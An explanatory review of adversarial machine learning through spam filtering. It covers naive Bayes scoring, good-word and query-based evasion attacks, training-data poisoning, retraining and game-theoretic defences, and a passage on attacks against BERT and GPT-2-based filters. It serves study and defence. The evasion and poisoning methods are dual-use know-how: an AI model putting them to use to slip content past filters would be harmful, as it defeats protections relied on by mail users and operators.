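# Adversarial learning: what spam filters show about algorithms in high-stakes decisions

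## How a spam filter decides, and what changes when senders react

Adversarial learning, or adversarial machine learning, is the study of classifiers whose inputs come from people who want a particular result. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from labelled examples, that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter is a classifier with two classes, spam and legitimate mail. Spammers want their messages classified as legitimate, and because they write the messages, they control much of the evidence the filter uses.

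Ferrara (2019), in *The History of Digital Spam*, traces the first reported case of spam to 1978, before the web existed, when Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a computer system to over 400 subscribers of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and therefore, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to come under attack. Another survey, *Wild Patterns* (2017), dates the field of adversarial machine learning to 2004 work on fooling simple spam filters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace it further back, to a 1988 work by Kearns and Li.

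Spam became the standard example partly because anyone can collect it. A researcher need only open an email account and advertise the address. Legitimate mail is harder to share because it is private, so one common test collection uses posts to a linguists' mailing list instead. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, pointed out that companies do not release their customers' transactions, and knew of no public dataset of genuine fraud. Fawcett also complained that most researchers treated filtering as sorting a fixed set of texts. A filter on a live account must handle a changing share of spam, errors that differ in seriousness, distorted text, topics that come and go, and senders who adapt. Many other real problems have the same features. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, chose spam for similar reasons but named a drawback. Reading a word takes a filter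 almost no computing power, whereas in a field such as counter-terrorism each measurement can require staff and expensive equipment and intrude on people's privacy.

### Learning from labelled mail

Early filters relied on rules that people wrote by hand. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reported that looking for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more of the mail he wanted.

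A statistical filter starts instead from two piles of mail that a person has labelled. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each. His program split every message into words and word-like fragments, counted how often each one occurred in each pile, and used the two counts to estimate how strongly it indicated spam. Each word or fragment is a feature, a property of the input that the classifier uses. Some of the best features were ones nobody would have thought to write a rule for. The fragment "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, and the word "describe" occurred in none of the spam messages.

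The usual way to combine the words is a method called naive Bayes. It gives each feature a weight, the logarithm of how much more often the feature occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds the weights up:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all features, of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

P(feature | spam) is the share of spam messages that have the feature. The first term accounts for how common spam is overall. If the score is above a threshold, the filter flags the message. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class, even though a message with "mortgage" in it is more likely to contain "lenders" too. Naive Bayes therefore tends to count the same evidence more than once, and its probabilities come out too close to 0 or 1, though it often classifies messages correctly.

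In this invented example, an email contains four words that the filter knows, and spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the opening term is zero.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| refinance | +2.0 |
| free | +1.5 |
| click | +0.5 |
| meeting | −1.0 |
| **Score** | **3.0** |

With a threshold of 0, the filter marks the email as spam. If the logarithms are natural ones, the weight of +2.0 means "refinance" is about 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the total of 3.0 means the odds are about 20 to 1 that the message is spam. Real messages can be much closer to the threshold. In one that Graham worked through, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" were strong evidence of spam, while "shortest", "mandatory" and "sorry" were evidence against it. The fifteen most telling words together gave a spam probability of 0.9027, just above Graham's threshold of 0.9.

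A filter makes a false positive when it flags a harmless input, such as a legitimate email, and a false negative when it lets through a harmful one, such as spam. A threshold of 0 treats the two errors as equally bad, but hardly any email users would agree. The filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) flagged a message only if it calculated a probability of spam above 99.9%, which corresponds to a score of about 6.9. At that threshold, the invented email above would have reached the inbox.

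Dalvi and colleagues measured how much more spam such caution lets through, using 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. When they set the penalty for blocking a legitimate message at 10 times the penalty for missing a spam, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. At 1,000 times, it missed 165 and blocked one.

### Drift and reaction

All of this assumes that future mail comes from the same source as the training mail, with the same words at the same rates. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this assumption stationarity in *The security of machine learning*. Without it, a low error rate on old messages is no reason to expect a low error rate on new ones. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on messages that arrived after the training messages. It caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail, but the people who wrote that junk had never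 had to get past this filter.

Suppose the sender of the invented email learns roughly how the filter works and adds four words with a weight of −1.0 each. The score falls from 3.0 to −1.0, and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. The weights still accurately describe the training mail, where those four words were a sign of legitimate messages, but the words are no longer a sign of legitimacy in this sender's mail.

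Mail also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. Fawcett found that "nigeria" and "assistance" suddenly became common in spam in one week of 2002, when a bank-transfer scam came into fashion. Before then, neither word had strongly indicated whether a message was spam. "Christmas" becomes more common late in the year. Researchers call this concept drift, and some learning methods allow for it, for instance by giving recent messages more influence. Dalvi and colleagues argued that such methods do not solve the adversarial problem, because they do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". The scam would have come into fashion whatever filters people were using, but the sender added the four words because of the weights this filter gives them, and would have added different words to get past a filter with other weights.

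Their experiments show that a filter can be barely affected by drift and still fail completely against a spammer who writes to beat it. To imitate drift, they trained filters on the linguists' mailing list and tested them on a different collection of messages, about conferences and jobs. The filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. To imitate a reaction, they let a simulated spammer who knew the filter's weights add up to 20 words to each message. Naive Bayes had missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the words were added, and it missed all of them afterward. The two declines are not strictly comparable because the tests used different mail, and few real spammers know a filter's weights.

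Senders' reactions do not always succeed. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) described the first spam that seemed designed to beat filters like his, and most of it was easier to catch than before. His filter gave "V1agra" a spam probability of 0.9998, against 0.9848 for "Viagra", because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate message. Adding random dictionary words had little effect either way. Graham still reported catching over 99.7% of spam. A filter that keeps learning from new mail can use a clumsy trick as evidence of spam. Graham thought that only rewriting spam in less spammy language was likely to work, and he expected this to be too much effort for most spammers. He was judging the spammers of 2003 and their tools, and he remarked that software could not do the rewriting for them without AI.

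### The Berkeley classification of attacks

Adding words is one of several possible attacks. Barreno and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted attacks by three questions. Does the attacker tamper with the training data, or only exploit the finished classifier? Is the aim to get harmful inputs through, or to have harmless ones blocked? Does the attacker care about one particular message (targeted) or a broad class of messages (indiscriminate)? The answers are independent, so there are eight kinds of attack. The table gives an email example for each combination of the first two answers, and each of these four can be targeted or indiscriminate.

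| | To get spam through | To block or disrupt legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| **By way of the training data** | Send harmless messages made of the words of a coming spam campaign | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to flag them |
| **Against the finished filter** | Disguise or reword the spam | Flood an inbox |

Poisoning usually means tampering with the training data, and evasion means changing an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. To illustrate poisoning, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only records which words occur cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it learns from the harmless one, it is more likely to let the spam through. The trick depends on the filter retraining before the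 spam arrives, and it would be harder with a word like "Viagra", which is already strong evidence of spam.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons a spammer might want a filter to block other people's mail. A user who keeps losing real messages may switch the filter off, and a dishonest business might want a competitor's orders to disappear. But the paper reports that the attacks known from real life tended to be evasion, aimed at getting spam into the inbox.

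Later work has kept this scheme and added to it. Huang and colleagues added attacks on privacy, which use a classifier's responses to extract confidential information about its training data. Vassilev and colleagues still divide attacks by stage and aim, but they also consider how much the attacker knows. This can range from everything about the system to only its verdicts on queries, which are test inputs the attacker submits. Large email providers have good reason to limit what attackers know. Ferrara suspects that much of the best work on spam detection is secret, partly because publishing a method helps spammers get around it.

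### What a verdict is worth after senders adapt

Validity is how well a score still indicates what the decision is about. One way to measure a mail filter's validity is to calculate what share of the messages it lets through are legitimate, which Sahami and colleagues call legitimate precision.

Suppose 100 emails arrive, 50 legitimate and 50 spam. The filter wrongly blocks 2 of the legitimate emails and catches 45 of the spam. So 48 legitimate emails and 5 spam emails reach the inbox, and 91% of what gets through is legitimate (48 of 53). Then the senders adapt, and the filter catches only 10 of the 50 spam emails. The inbox now holds 48 legitimate emails and 40 spam, and the legitimate share falls to 55% (48 of 88). The filter itself hasn't changed and still blocks only 2 of the 50 legitimate emails, so an operator who watched for complaints about lost mail would not notice the extra spam.

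This figure can also fall without manipulation, simply because more spam arrives. In one set of measurements that Fawcett cites, spam made up from 32% to 90% of a user's daily mail within a single month. If spam rises from half of the mail to 90%, and the filter still catches 90% of spam and passes 96% of legitimate messages, only about 52% of the messages that pass will be legitimate, slightly worse than after the attack. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check a sample of messages by hand and work out what share of the spam the filter catches. That share stays at 90% if there is simply more spam, but drops to 20% if the senders have adapted.

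### Why the subjects of high-stakes decisions may do the same

A decision is high-stakes if it strongly affects a person's liberty, health, income or opportunities. Examples include whether to hire someone, lend to them, pay their welfare benefit or release them before trial. The high stakes give people a motive to alter the inputs, and some of the people who do this are criminals. Vassilev and colleagues describe the face recognition service ID.me, which several US states used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the check by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

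Other people who try to change an algorithm's decision are not criminals. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes a college that admits students by a formula based on test scores, grades and activities. An applicant whom the formula would reject has good reason to change those numbers, by lying about them or by paying for test preparation. The study of such cases is called strategic classification, and Vorobeychik argues that its mathematics is nearly identical to that of spam. In both, someone looks for a feasible change to the inputs that produces the decision they want. In admissions, the change may only game the formula or may make the applicant a better student, a distinction that hardly arises with spam.

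The spam models also assume that only spammers change their messages. In the game that Dalvi and colleagues set up, legitimate senders leave their mail as it is. This assumption is less plausible where a wrong decision can deny someone a job or a loan. A borrower who would repay but would be rejected by the model has as much reason to alter the inputs as one who would default, and in the first borrower's case the altered inputs would lead to the right decision.

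## Adding innocent words to spam

The sender of the invented email got it past the filter by adding four words, each with a weight of −1.0. Weaker words also work if the sender adds more of them. Six words with a weight of −0.5 each bring the score from 3.0 down to exactly 0, which is no longer above the threshold. The sender can put the words at the bottom of the email, because neither a word's position nor its relevance to the rest of the message affects the naive Bayes score. Researchers call this a good word attack, where a good word is one that is common in legitimate mail and rare in spam.

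Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew the filter's weights. Several experiments in 2004 and 2005 measured how well a sender could evade a filter without knowing its weights, by guessing or by sending test messages.

### Guesses and test messages

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the spam filter POPFile that he presented at an MIT conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 such messages to one user, each containing a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. He used these notifications to train a second filter, which identified a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

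Some of the words, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", looked arbitrary. In *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a programmers' mailing list, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Good words differ from person to person, which makes a filter trained on one person's mail hard to beat. A sender would have to send thousands of messages to each inbox to find the words that work.

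There were easier ways to guess a person's innocent words. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, reported checking uncommon words that appeared near his email address in public places. About 40% of them were purely innocent to his own filter. Peters had occasionally seen spammers reply to a person's post on a public mailing list and quote the whole post, which is almost certain to contain words that the person's filter counts as innocent. He thought this was a poor way to sell anything, since people who open what looks like a reply and find an advertisement are more likely to be angry than to buy.

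Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also published in 2004, compared two ways of guessing which words would help spam get past a filter. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail drawn from a collection of 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They took a very short advertisement for anti-spyware software and added between 10 and 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words.

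CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also label mail "unsure", let through 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words, it let none through but labeled 978 "unsure", and even with 400 dictionary words it let through only 858. After Wittel and Wu added the original advertisement to the training mail, SpamBayes let through 735 of the versions with 100 common words, but it still let through every version with 200.

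Dictionary words succeeded against SpamBayes, which conflicts with Graham-Cumming's figure of 0.04%. Wittel and Wu suggest that the training mail or the way the filters combine scores may explain the difference. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that their test messages had hardly any header information (the technical lines about sender and route), which most such filters use heavily. The experiment used one advertisement and two filters, which gave opposite results, so it could not show how vulnerable filters were in general.

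### Half a million Hotmail messages

In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* reported a much larger test, using mail that Hotmail volunteers had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained one filter for all users because few had labelled many messages. The training set was 500,000 messages from before May 2004, and the test set was 10,000 messages that different users received in the first days of that month. The filter used just under 290,000 features, including words and header properties.

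They trained two filters on this mail, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (maxent). Both add up weights, but naive Bayes sets each weight separately, whereas maxent adjusts them all together until their sum predicts the labels as well as possible.

Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail. That is far more than any user would accept, though some of these apparent errors were messages that users had mislabelled. The filters were easier to beat at a 5% rate, because this required a higher threshold and blocked spam then needed a smaller reduction in its score to get through.

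To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the invented email were that median message, each of its six added words would have a rescaled weight of about −0.17.

Random dictionary words had positive weights on average, so adding them to spam backfired by making it look more like spam. Graham had seen little effect from them in 2003, because most of them had never occurred in either his spam or his legitimate mail. But by 2004 most email was spam, and senders had padded so much of it with random words that any obscure word in a filter's training mail had probably come from spam.

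The most common words in ordinary English worked better, but a sender needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and on the texts used to find the most common words. These words are also common in spam, so each has only a small effect.

The successful attacks used words that are common in ordinary text and rare in spam. Spammers cannot easily read other people's legitimate mail, but news articles, old discussion posts and spam are all public. Ranking words by how much more often they occur in the articles or posts than in spam imitates the calculation naive Bayes uses to set its weights, with public text in place of private mail. The public text did not have to closely resemble the mail. Adding 112 words chosen with the help of Reuters news stories from 1987 was enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 words chosen with the help of discussion posts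 from 1992 did the same against maxent.

The paper's headline figure of 150 words or fewer is for a sender who uses the best word list against each filter. The best list against one filter was the worst against the other. The Reuters list, which worked best against naive Bayes, took 735 words against maxent, and the list from discussion posts, which worked best against maxent, took 257 against naive Bayes. A sender with no feedback would not know which list to use.

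A sender with an account behind the filter can find out which words help spam get through. Lowd and Meek simulated a sender who starts with one message that passes and one that the filter blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is only just spam. If adding a single word gets it through again, that word must have a negative weight. The sender can repeat the test with other words to build a list of good ones, and use more queries to find the strongest. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

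| Method | Naive Bayes | Maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

So 30 words are enough against either filter if the sender sends more than 60,000 test messages. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but 10,000 possibly too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

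Maxent was easier to beat with queries than naive Bayes, but it missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail. Anyone who had chosen between the two filters by those error rates would have picked the more vulnerable one. Maxent was more accurate partly because it relied heavily on some features. Its strongest innocent feature had a rescaled weight of −0.63, nearly two thirds of what the median blocked message needed to get through, while the strongest in naive Bayes had −0.13. When Lowd and Meek retrained maxent to keep its weights smaller, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Shrinking the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

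### The cheapest change that passes

An attacker can use the same list of good words on any number of messages. In the companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) study the more general problem of how many queries it takes to find a version of a single message that passes the filter and is nearly as good, for the attacker, as the best possible one.

The attacker starts with an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it has a cost:

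cost of a version = the sum, over all features, of (price of changing the feature) × (size of the change)

The minimum adversarial cost is the lowest cost of changing a spam email so that the filter passes it. Suppose every change to the invented email costs 1. Adding six words then costs 6, but deleting "refinance" and "free" costs only 2 and brings the score to −0.5. A mortgage seller is unlikely to want to delete "refinance", though. If deleting that word costs 10, the lowest-cost option is to delete "free" and add three of the innocent words, which costs 4.

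Lowd and Meek prove that when a filter adds up weights for yes/no features, such as the presence of a word, an attacker who sees only its verdicts can always find a version of a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of queries needed grows polynomially with the number of features, rather than exponentially as in an exhaustive search.

The method begins with a message that already passes and differs from the ideal one in many ways. It undoes these differences one at a time, keeping each correction that leaves the verdict unchanged. It also tries to replace two changes with a single different one. When neither step works any more, it stops. Suppose it stopped at 20 changes although 9 would have been enough. The 9 would have to do the same work as the 20, so at least one of them would be strong enough to replace two of the weakest of the 20, and the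 method would not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two versions share.)

The result is stronger for numeric features. The attacker can get as close as desired to the minimum cost by changing only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost.

The method did better in practice than guaranteed. Lowd and Meek ran it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using the same Hotmail data. The table shows the medians for two lists. In the worst run, the method changed 50% more words than the minimum needed.

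| Words the attacker could try | Filter | Changes | Cost above minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 14% | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maxent | 10 | 17% | 119,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 12% | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maxent | 12 | 16% | 9,000 |

These figures exclude the runs that failed at the start, 16.3% of those against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maxent. In these runs, swapping words in the message body never changed the filter's classification, because other features, such as the headers, outweighed the words. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from a different pair of messages would usually solve this.

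### What a verdict gives away

The simulated attacker saw only whether the filter blocked each query, not its weights, scores or training messages. If the features are numbers, this is enough to work out the relative weights as precisely as the attacker likes. With yes/no features, learning the whole rule can be very hard. Lowd and Meek prove that even determining whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. But the attacker finds an easy way past the filter without learning the whole rule. Secret weights therefore offer limited protection if people can submit inputs freely and see the results. Public bodies that keep their scoring rules secret face the same problem.

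Hiding the filter's verdicts from spammers gives more protection. Graham-Cumming points out that query attacks fail if the sender gets no feedback, which requires sending no delivery-failure notices and loading no remote images in messages. This works well for one person's filter. A large provider cannot hide its verdicts as easily, because a spammer can open an account there and look in the spam folder. Lowd and Meek also considered giving some wrong verdicts on purpose. But an attacker could average out random errors by repeating each query, and the filter would make more mistakes on everyone else's mail.

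A large provider has an advantage, though, because the queries arrive on its own servers. It could look for one sender submitting tens of thousands of slightly different messages, which happens unnoticed in both papers while the filter stays the same. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, consider it impractical to query the filter about every word, because real attackers have limited access and try to avoid detection by sending few queries. The numbers from 2005 are best read as measurements of how much an attacker can learn from a fixed filter. They don't show what spammers could do to Hotmail, even in 2004.

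### Retraining

Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence among those they considered. They rejected the idea of looking for lists of unrelated words, because a sender could search the web for paragraphs with many good words or use a language model to turn such words into sentences.

The researchers took 5,000 of the test messages and added good words to each spam message until it passed the filter, giving up after 100 words. They then retrained the filters with these messages included and tested them on the other 5,000. Before retraining, the added words got 63% to 87% of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and more than 99% past maxent. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and sometimes slightly more, because the training data now included spam containing those words.

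The test favoured retraining. The attacker used the same word lists before and after the filter was retrained, and Lowd and Meek used results on the test data to choose how heavily to weight the new messages. They also had to "assume (and hope!)" that a provider can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They end their other paper by asking whether knowing how to beat a filter today will be of any use tomorrow.

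Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, confirmed that retraining works. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam removed much of the attack's effect. With 30, padding made spam easier to catch. But they stress that the benefit lasts only as long as spammers keep using words from the padded spam the filter was trained on. A filter that learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam may also start to flag legitimate mail. Wittel and Wu had already called for tests of this side effect.

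### Judging the parts of a message separately

Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a defence that would work against words the filter had not yet seen in spam. Their filter divides each message into parts, judges them separately and flags the message if any part looks like spam, so innocent words in one part cannot make up for a sales pitch in another. The simplest version cuts the message in half. A better version sorts the message's words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and those in between.

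They tested these filters on 36,674 messages in date order, always training on earlier mail than they tested on. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam, and set the thresholds so that 90% of flagged messages were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught, no words added | Spam caught, 500 words added to half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression (a form of maxent) | 98.6% | 56.7% |
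| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Naive Bayes did about as well as a filter that caught all of the untouched spam and none of the padded spam. Sorting the words nearly eliminated the problem, but it caught about two percentage points less spam when there was no attack. Cutting messages in half helped less. That method caught only 50.6% of the spam when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the message instead of putting them at the end.

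Jorgensen and colleagues also tried ignoring innocent words altogether. Added words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than about three quarters of the spam. Innocent words are evidence about most mail, and a filter that ignores them has trouble distinguishing a legitimate message that mentions a loan from spam offering one. When an attacker knew the training mail and the filter's features exactly and padded every spam message, the filter that sorts words still caught 74% of spam, while the ordinary filters caught less than 6%. But more than a fifth of the messages the sorting filter flagged were legitimate, and Jorgensen and colleagues count all the filters as defeated in that case.

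### Other words, other filters

A sender can also disguise spam without adding words. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, noted that some filters had learned to treat blocks of added words as a sign of spam. They wrote a program that replaces suspicious words with less suspicious synonyms, and tried it on 100 spam messages from May 2007. With the replacements, the filter DSPAM missed 53 messages instead of 25, Gmail missed 23 instead of 15, and SpamAssassin missed 31 instead of 25. The replacements also made the English worse, and in one advertisement "weight loss" became "weight passing".

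SpamAssassin resisted better because, besides the words in a message, it checked the links against lists of addresses known from spam. One listed link could be enough to get the message blocked, whatever the text. Karlberger and colleagues also report that in three archives of spam from 2006, about 80% of the hundred most frequent words in one month were among the hundred most frequent in another. A sender who knows which words look suspicious can therefore use that knowledge for months, even if each new list of innocent words stops working after the filter retrains.

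Recent filters use neural networks, which can take word order into account. Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six such filters on spam messages to which they had added a legitimate sentence. The overall accuracy of five filters fell by 0.1 to 7.2 percentage points. Only the spam had changed, and it made up about half of the test mail, so the largest of these falls means that roughly one in seven spam messages got through that would have been caught before. The paper's table shows the sixth filter's accuracy falling to 59%, which contradicts the paper's statement that all six were highly resilient to this attack. Adding a single sentence is also a much weaker attack than adding 100 or more words, as in the earlier experiments.

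Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested whether good words found by studying an older type of filter also work against filters built on the language models BERT and GPT-2. They added the words to spam, both as loose words and as sentences, and concluded that the newer filters are susceptible too. If so, a sender could do all the testing on a private copy of some other filter, and the provider would see no queries. But these filters read at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so a few words added at the beginning could have pushed the sales pitch past that limit. A filter that reads the whole message would not have this weakness.

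## A filter that anticipates the spammer

Retraining fixes a filter only after disguised spam has arrived and someone has labelled it. Dalvi and colleagues tried to predict the disguise instead. They treated filtering as a game, calculated the spammer's best move against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and built a second filter to catch the messages this move produces.

### What each side gains and pays

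The spammer in this game gains 20 points for each spam message that reaches an inbox, gains nothing for one that the filter blocks, and loses points for every change to a message. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, losing 1 point for each. The filter's operator gains 1 point for each message the filter classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message that gets through. The operator loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment. The operator also loses points for measuring a message's features, but this loss is negligible for email.

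The operator's payoffs determine the threshold. Flagging a message is worthwhile on average only if

P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) > (1 + cost of blocking a legitimate message) / 2

At a cost of 10, the odds must be better than 5.5 to 1, which corresponds to a score of about 1.7. At a cost of 1,000, they must be better than about 500 to 1, a score of about 6.2. The invented email scores 3.0, which is above the first threshold and below the second. The examples here use a threshold of 0, which corresponds to a cost of 1.

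The spammer looks for the cheapest disguise:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to: reduction in score ≥ score − threshold

This problem is NP-hard in general, but rounding the weights to whole units makes it manageable. When all words are equally hard to add, the spammer can solve it by adding the available word that makes the message look least like spam, then the next best, until the message passes.

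The spammer uses the disguise only if it costs less than it earns. The invented email needs six words with a weight of −0.5 each. They cost 6 and success earns 20, so the spammer adds them and gains 14. If no stronger words are available, a message with a score of 10 or more would need at least 20 words, which would cost at least 20. The spammer would gain nothing by disguising it, so he leaves it as it is and the filter blocks it.

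### The filter's reply

Some spam that looks innocent to the first filter began as obvious spam. Legitimate senders do not change their mail in this model, so the second filter has to correct only one quantity, the probability that a spam message arrives in a particular form:

corrected P(message | spam) = P(message | spam) + the sum of P(original | spam), over all originals whose cheapest disguise is this message

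The first term counts only if the spammer would have sent the message without changing it.

The invented email has six added words and a score of exactly 0. Suppose that no other available words are as strong, and that each of the six occurs in 5% of spam, as does "meeting". The filter tries removing one word at a time. Without any one of the six, the score would be 0.5, and the smallest change that would disguise the email would be to put that word back. The same is true of "meeting", which was in the email from the start, because the filter can't distinguish added words from original ones. There are therefore seven possible originals. Since 95% of spam lacks the removed word and 5% contains it, each original is 19 times as probable as the message itself. The corrected probability is 1 + 7 × 19 = 134 times the old one, which adds about 4.9 to the score, and the filter flags the email.

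The full sum also includes originals that lack several of the words. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a spammer disguises a message in the easiest way, undoing part of the disguise always leaves a spam message whose easiest disguise produces the same disguised message. Removing one word at a time is therefore enough to identify every suspicious message. In their experiments, counting only the originals that lack a single word worked well.

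This correction does not affect a legitimate message far below the threshold. Removing one word would not make the filter classify it as spam, so the message cannot be any spammer's easiest disguise. Oddly, the second filter lets through the invented email in its original form, without the six words. A spammer who maximised profit would never send that version, so its corrected probability among spam is zero.

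### Results on the linguists' mailing list

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from the linguists' list. The table shows the results when blocking a legitimate message has a penalty of 10.

| What the spammer does | Plain filter: spam missed | Plain filter: legitimate mail blocked | Anticipating filter: spam missed | Anticipating filter: legitimate mail blocked |
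|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Adds words, paying by the letter | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

When spammers added words to their messages, the anticipating filter did as well as the plain filter did before the attack. It also blocked no legitimate mail, because it assumes that a spam-like message with no disguise is legitimate. The same rule would let the original invented email through, and the table has no figures for how much unaltered spam the filter would miss.

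The anticipating filter's results were weaker in the synonym test, where the spammer could replace a word only with one that a dictionary database lists as a synonym, at a penalty of 1 per replacement. The filter still missed 164 messages, and 229 when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 1,000. This test also counted how often each word occurs, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

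All these results describe a spammer who does exactly what the filter's designers predicted, so they show that the calculation works when the prediction is right.

### When the spammer responds again

The spammer in these tests still believes that the filter is plain naive Bayes. A spammer who knew about the anticipating filter could send the invented email unchanged. The operator could prevent this by running both filters and blocking whatever either one flags, though this would bring back the plain filter's false positives. Even then, the spammer could get past both filters by adding four weaker words, with a weight of −0.25 each, to the six. The score would fall to −1.0, and removing any one word would no longer bring it above 0, so the anticipating filter would find no possible originals. The ten words would cost 10, half of what the spammer earns when a message gets through.

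Several later papers make this criticism. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that the game stops after two moves, so the spammer never responds to the improved filter. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio object that each player adapts only once.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated a game of repeated rounds. After each round, the spammer used the current filter's verdicts to train a naive Bayes copy of it, then disguised the next round's spam to beat the copy. The filter in turn anticipated an attack on that copy. The filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never settled, and the filter's average payoff alternated between two values.

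The cause was the list of good words. In one round the spammer adds the most innocent words, which makes them common in spam. The next copy of the filter no longer gives them innocent weights, so the spammer drops them. Once they disappear from spam, the following copy gives them innocent weights again and they return to the top of the list. Each copy learned from only one round of mail, and a filter that also learned from older spam might not restore the innocent weights so quickly.

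### What each side has to know

The model assumes that both sides know everything relevant: the filter's weights, the cost of each change and the payoffs. Lowd and Meek called the spammer's perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic, so they studied attackers who have to learn about it by querying it. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that full knowledge was unlikely but thought that each side could make a rough guess about the other.

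Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, built a filter that simulates many possible spammers rather than assuming one with known costs. Each simulated spammer has slightly different payoffs and a different estimate of the chance of getting caught. In the sum, the filter weights each possible original message by the share of these spammers who would turn it into the message that arrived. Under Dalvi and colleagues' assumptions, each share would be either 0 or 1.

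The researchers tested the method on a collection of 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add at most one word. It classified more than 90% of messages correctly and did better on the altered mail than plain naive Bayes did on the original mail. In this test, the spammer's true payoffs were at the centre of the range they had assumed. They then made the spammer's estimate of the chance of getting caught differ from the one they had assumed. Accuracy stayed above 87%, and when the error was large, the method beat a version that relied on a single fixed estimate. When the spammer behaved almost exactly as expected, allowing for a lot of uncertainty made the filter slightly worse.

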